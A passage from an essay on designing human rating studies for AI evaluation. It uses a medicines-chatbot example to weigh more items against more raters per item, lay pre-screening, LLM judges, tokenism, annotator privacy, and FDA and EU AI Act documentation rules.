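The company can test part of this disagreement by showing each version to different patients and asking what they would take for a headache. If equally few choose ibuprofen after either version, the clinicians' worry was probably unfounded and the company should use the gentler one. If more choose ibuprofen after the gentler version, the company has to weigh the risk of bleeding against the discomfort of a blunt warning. It should decide which takes priority before the ratings arrive, and for a dangerous drug interaction I think it should be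 safety.

### More items or more raters per item?

The company could also spend its 75 clinician hours on 900 answers with one rating each. If it only wants an average score, this is better. For N items with K ratings each,

variance of the average = (variance between items) / N + (remaining variance) / (N × K)

The budget fixes the total number of ratings, so spreading them over more answers reduces the error from sampling answers without increasing the error from individual ratings. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.36, as in HealthBench, the margin of error is about 24% narrower with 900 answers rated once each than with 300 rated three times each. Extra chatbot answers cost almost nothing to produce, but with one rating per answer, the company would rely on a single clinician to notice each harmful one.

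More items are also better in some comparisons between systems. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that collecting one label each for more items is the best way to find the more accurate of two models that give yes-or-no answers. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends one rating per translation and more documents for evaluating machine translation. The researchers had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. They then simulated smaller studies by sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings, and measured how often a repeat study preserved the differences that the first had found.

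Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all raters equal shares of the work and having the same rater judge every system's translation of a given document. That way, a strict rater lowers every system's score on that document.

In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that the best balance between items and raters depends on the measure. Adding items usually helps more when a project scores models against the majority vote. Adding raters usually helps more when the aim is to test whether a model reproduces the range of opinion, because one rater can't show whether people split 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

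In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study how many items and raters a statistical test needs to tell two models apart. They fitted probability distributions to real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and other subjects, then drew simulated human ratings from them. They also simulated two models, one that answered exactly as people do and one with added noise. On every dataset, at least one measure could distinguish the models with no more than 1,000 ratings in total, nearly always with more than ten raters per item.

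That figure is for the most favourable measure on each dataset. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found in an earlier simulation that, even with 1,000 items, a common measure of error needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. The two studies used different measures and different amounts of noise, so neither total is a safe target for a new project.

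Both simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for people rating many items. In the toxicity data, the same few raters judged batches of 20 comments. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

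Their results also show that the rule about majority votes has exceptions. For accuracy, the best number of raters per item was one for toxicity, but 40 for chatbot safety and 100 for offensiveness across countries, probably because the toxicity comments differed more from one another. The distributions fitted in 2025 imply that a single rating has a reliability of about 0.27 for toxicity and 0.10 for the other two datasets. When single ratings are this unreliable, a project needs many per item to find out what the majority thinks. The project can estimate this reliability in a pilot round before committing its budget.

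These simulations fit the medicines example less well than the translation study does, because they compare models that act as raters, while the company's clinicians rate the chatbot's answers directly. The simulations also increase the number of answers from each model whenever they increase the number of human raters per item. To compare two chatbots' average scores, I would follow the translation study and pay for ratings of more answers. Three clinicians per answer are worth the money when the company is deciding which answers to withdraw.

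The number of raters can also change the result in a close case. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a test of whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators. In six borderline cases, a judge failed with three human ratings per item but passed with ten. *AltRA-Test* also recommends using at least 100 items, since models that passed with 300 had usually already passed with about 100.

### Ways to ease the trade-off

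Separate panels, as in the medicines example, are the best default when a task contains both kinds of question. They help less when a single question needs both kinds of knowledge, such as whether dietary advice is medically sound and realistic for a family in rural Rwanda. A local clinician may be able to answer that alone. Otherwise, a clinician and a local resident would have to discuss it.

A quota among experts suits factual questions on which qualified people may disagree. The company might require at least five of its 15 clinicians to work outside large hospitals, because those clinicians see patients who can't easily get a blood test. But quotas don't make experts representative of the public, since doctors of every background share a medical training.

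Training lay annotators works well when the task is mainly to apply a rule, as when crowd workers learned to highlight diseases in research abstracts. It is a mistake when the task is to judge whether a text is clear to patients, because patients who have been taught what "anticoagulant" means can no longer show whether other patients would understand the word.

The fourth option, expert review of a lay first pass, can save the most money but can also miss the most problems. Suppose trained lay reviewers read the 300 answers and flag 90 as suspicious, and three clinicians check only those. The clinicians' time falls from 75 hours to 22.5. But if the lay reviewers flag only 18 of the 30 harmful answers, the clinicians never see the other 12.

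The company can detect this by also giving the clinicians a random 50 of the 210 unflagged answers, which takes another 12.5 hours. They should find about three harmful ones, which suggests that roughly a dozen of the 210 are harmful. The clinicians shouldn't know which answers the lay reviewers flagged, since that could influence their ratings. Another way to choose what experts see is to predict which items are difficult, as Yang and colleagues did with trial abstracts, and it needs the same random check.

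Cheap, weak labels are more useful for training a model than for testing one, because a weak label in a test set can mark a correct answer as wrong. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) set the price of a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents, and compared ways of dividing a training budget between them. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024. These thresholds are averages over five tasks with two possible answers, and they would change with the prices, so a medical project shouldn't adopt them directly.

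### Objections

Two panels and 175 hours are too expensive for many projects. One option is to have an LLM judge do some of the rating. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses the judge's ratings to make an estimate based on human ratings more precise. People rate a sample of the answers, the judge rates all of them, and the project uses the sample to correct the judge. According to the paper, this reduces the number of human reviews needed even if the judge predicts people's ratings only modestly well.

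Suppose the judge's ratings explain 30% of the variance in clinicians' ratings. If the judge rates 1,000 answers and clinicians rate a random 200, the standard formula gives an average as precise as one from about 263 clinician ratings. This saves the company about 63 clinician ratings when estimating the average, but it still won't know which of the other 800 answers are harmful.

A model might replace some of the patients too. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that one model's estimate of a group's view was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct human labels. This is more encouraging than Hu and Collier's results with personas, although it concerns a group's average view, not how individuals differ. Ten patients would still be more accurate. If the model matches three to five people, the average of ten would have 30% to 50% of the model's squared error.

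Another objection is that recruiting for diversity produces tokenism, because a project may hire one person from a minority and present that person's ratings as the minority's view. If 70% of a group holds an opinion, one member chosen at random differs from the majority view 30% of the time, the majority of three members 22% of the time, and the majority of nine 10% of the time. A project that wants to report a group's view needs to recruit enough of its members, and shouldn't claim to know that view if it can't.

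Tokenism can also mean asking people for their opinion and then ignoring it. Fixing the aggregation rule in advance helps prevent this. If the company has promised to rewrite any answer that fewer than six of ten patients find clear, it can't easily overrule the patients later to meet a deadline.

Keeping individual labels and background details also creates a privacy risk. In a study with three annotators per country, colleagues could probably identify someone from their age and sex alone. Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing annotators' characteristics, or even weights calculated from them, may raise confidentiality concerns, and note that collecting these details may require ethics board approval. A project can reduce the risk by publishing individual labels without demographic details and reporting group results only for groups above a minimum size, such as ten. Researchers who need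 the full records could apply for access. With these limits, outsiders can't check what the smallest groups thought, and those are often the groups the project was trying to include.

Finally, quotas can give the few experts who meet them much more work than the others. Suppose two of the company's 15 clinicians belong to an ethnic minority, and the company wants every answer to be rated by one of them. Each would have to rate 150 answers, which takes 12.5 hours, while the other 13 clinicians would work for less than four hours each. This is also bad for the data, because two people's habits would determine a third of the ratings.

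It is better to set the quota for the whole panel and give everyone the same amount of work. If the two clinicians also advise on guidelines or explain cultural references, the company should pay them separately for that work. If it wants to know how patients from the minority experience the answers, it should ask a larger number of those patients.

### What documentation and rules ask for

Some standards ask who the annotators were, while others ask mainly about the people whose data the annotators labelled.

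| Document | What it covers about annotators | What it covers about the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Background and training | Who wrote or spoke the text, and in what setting | Voluntary |
| *CrowdWorkSheets* | Selection, perspectives and working conditions | Analysis, release and maintenance | Voluntary |
| FDA draft guidance | Expertise, instructions and disagreement | Whether patients and clinical sites are representative | Draft, non-binding |
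| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Labelling as a process, but not who does it | Relevance, representativeness and errors | Law for high-risk systems |

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a short description called a data statement. It gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the people who produced the text and, separately, of those who annotated it, along with the annotators' relevant training. If pharmacists labelled a set of patient reviews, readers could see from the data statement that the pharmacists differed from the patients.

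*CrowdWorkSheets* covers a project from the wording of the task to the maintenance of the finished dataset, including the choice of platform and the annotators' pay. Its questions include whether some perspectives matter especially for the task and how the project sought them out, so it is useful both before and after recruitment.

Neither document sets a minimum standard, but a project could borrow from the scoring scheme that Kunilovskaya and colleagues used in their audit. They expected every paper to report ten details, including recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, pay and whether the researchers discarded any annotations. They expected demographic details only for subjective tasks.

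The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes what manufacturers should submit to sell a device that uses AI. The guidance uses the term "reference standard" for the best available account of each patient's true condition, which is close to a labelling project's reference labels.

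If clinicians set that standard, the FDA asks how many there were, their qualifications, what information they saw and how the manufacturer combined their judgements. It also asks how much the clinicians differed from one another or from their own earlier judgements. For data annotation, it asks about the annotators' expertise, training and instructions, and recommends that they work without knowing one another's decisions. Manufacturers should also have a plan for correcting wrong labels.

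The guidance doesn't specify how many clinicians are enough or which specialties they should come from. Its section on representativeness covers patients, equipment and hospitals, and suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A manufacturer could follow that suggestion and still have three colleagues from one hospital label all the data. It would have to disclose their number and qualifications, but it would not have to show that they represent the wider profession.

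The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

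Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must certify, but a general chatbot that answers questions about medicines may not count as high-risk. The article lists annotation and labelling among the processes that need proper management. It requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used and, as far as possible, free of errors.

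The Act sets no qualifications for annotators and doesn't require a varied pool. A manufacturer would probably still need to explain who labelled the data to show that the labels contain few errors. If the labels record opinions, such as whether an answer is respectful, "free of errors" gives little guidance, because the Act doesn't specify whose opinion counts as correct.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so manufacturers should check which dates are in force.
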